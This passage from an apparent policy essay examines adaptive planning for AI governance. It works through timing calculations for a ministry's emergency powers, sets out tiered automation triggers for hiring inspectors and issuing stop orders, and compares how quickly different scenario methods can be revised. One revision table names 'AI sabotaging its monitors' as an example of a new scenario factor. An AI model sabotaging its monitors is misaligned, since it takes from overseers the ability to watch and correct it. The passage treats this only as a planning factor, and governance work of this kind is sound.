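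The case study relied on many simplifications, including steady climate change, and Haasnoot and colleagues call it only a first test. Adaptive plans can also fail. According to Lempert, the plans analysts designed for the Colorado River failed in a group of scenarios that might require much more drastic changes. Even so, a good contingency plan can reduce the need for a good forecast. When someone asked the head of planning at Southern California's main water district whether he trusted the climate models, he said not necessarily, but he did trust the agency's contingency plans.

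### When a signpost comes too late

The Dutch government would have decades to respond to a rising sea, while an AI ministry might have months. A signpost is useful only if

detection time + decision time + delivery time < time left before the harm

Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Suppose the ministry makes this the trigger for its emergency powers, and AI surpasses human experts in every field 18 months after the trigger is met. The ministry surveys developers once a year and needs two months to analyze the answers, so it could take 14 months to notice that the trigger has been met. Ministers then need three months to decide, and passing the law and hiring inspectors takes another 24 months. In that case, the powers take effect 41 months after the trigger is met, which is too late because AI surpassed human experts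 almost two years earlier.

The table shows how much different preparations would help. All the times are invented, and detection times are the longest possible.

| Preparation | Detection | Decision | Delivery | Total months | If 18 months remain | If 6 months remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a yearly survey | 14 | 3 | 24 | 41 | 23 late | 35 late |
| Monthly reports | 2 | 3 | 24 | 29 | 11 late | 23 late |
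| Law passed and inspectors hired, with a yearly survey | 14 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 1 late | 13 late |
| Monthly reports, law and inspectors | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 11 to spare | 1 late |
| The same, and an agency can act without ministers | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 13.5 to spare | 1.5 to spare |

Better monitoring gains 12 months and advance preparation gains 22, but the ministry needs both to be sure of acting within 18 months. If only six months remain, it must also decide in advance who can act. The ministry should create the powers without waiting for the evidence it may reasonably require before using them.

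Even the fastest plan may be too optimistic. It allows one month to analyze the data, but METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and still produced a wide range of estimates. If the analysis took that long here, it would use up almost all of the plan's 1.5-month margin. The signpost also depends on information that companies control. Sarma and colleagues note that AI developers may be reluctant to share such measurements because of competition and possible regulation, and developers would be more reluctant still if the measurements could trigger a stop order.

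The ministry could choose an earlier trigger. If the automated share of research doubles every six months, lowering the trigger from 50% to 25% gives the ministry six more months. But automation might stall at 30%, which would make the earlier trigger a false alarm. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. One solution is to use several triggers and reserve the later ones for the costlier steps. At 12.5% the ministry could hire inspectors, at 25% it could begin inspections, and at 50% it could consider a stop order. The stop order comes last because stopping a harmless training run could cost a company billions, far more than the ministry would waste by hiring inspectors too early.

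Someone also has to monitor the indicators. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* addresses who should monitor what, when and for whom. If a plan leaves this open, its trigger may never go off. Mengesha adds that without steady funding and skilled staff, live indicators end up being checked only periodically. In the example above, that could make a plan with 11 months to spare a month late.

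### How quickly each method can be revised

The scenarios behind a plan go out of date too. GO-Science replaced its 2023 AI scenarios in June 2026, and by November the AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds that progress would be faster than in the fastest new scenario. The older US National Planning Scenarios stayed in use much longer than they should have. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they were still influencing a list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

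How long a revision takes depends on what has changed:

| Change | Disjoint vignettes | Coherent scenario set | Exploratory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts expect powerful AI sooner | Rewrite the stories that depend on the date | Check the timing in every scenario | Change the range of dates and rerun |
| A new factor appears, such as AI sabotaging its monitors | Write one new story | Add an axis and place every scenario on it | Write and test new equations |
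| The ministry amends its policy | Reread each story | Reread each scenario | Change the policy in the code and rerun |

Vignettes are usually the quickest to update, because one person can write a new story in a day without needing agreement on axes. A model can be faster still if only the numbers change. RAND has used high-performance computers to demonstrate real-time analysis for the Colorado River at a workshop. But a new factor can take months to model, and the team may have to find new data and check that the old results still hold. Coherent sets tend to be slowest when many departments use them, since each may have built plans on the old version.

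Scenarios that change every month can't serve as a common baseline. A ministry could keep its official set fixed for a year and issue short vignettes in the meantime, each labeled with its date and the new evidence behind it. Mengesha and colleagues' matrix can also be updated gradually. Adding a scenario means rating 65 new pairs but doesn't change the existing ratings, and applying a new decision rule takes almost no work.

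Some results stay valid after the scenarios that produced them are out of date. An arrival date may be obsolete within months, but a finding that nobody can sign a stop order on a weekend remains true until the law changes. Similarly, if a model shows that the powers fail when an order takes more than eight weeks, a new forecast changes that limit only if it changes the assumed speed of the takeoff.

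A signpost can also trigger a review of the scenario set itself. GO-Science could agree in advance to review its set whenever a forecasting group it trusts gives even odds of a milestone arriving earlier than in the set's fastest scenario. If it had adopted that rule in June and trusted the AI Futures Project, the review would have started in November.
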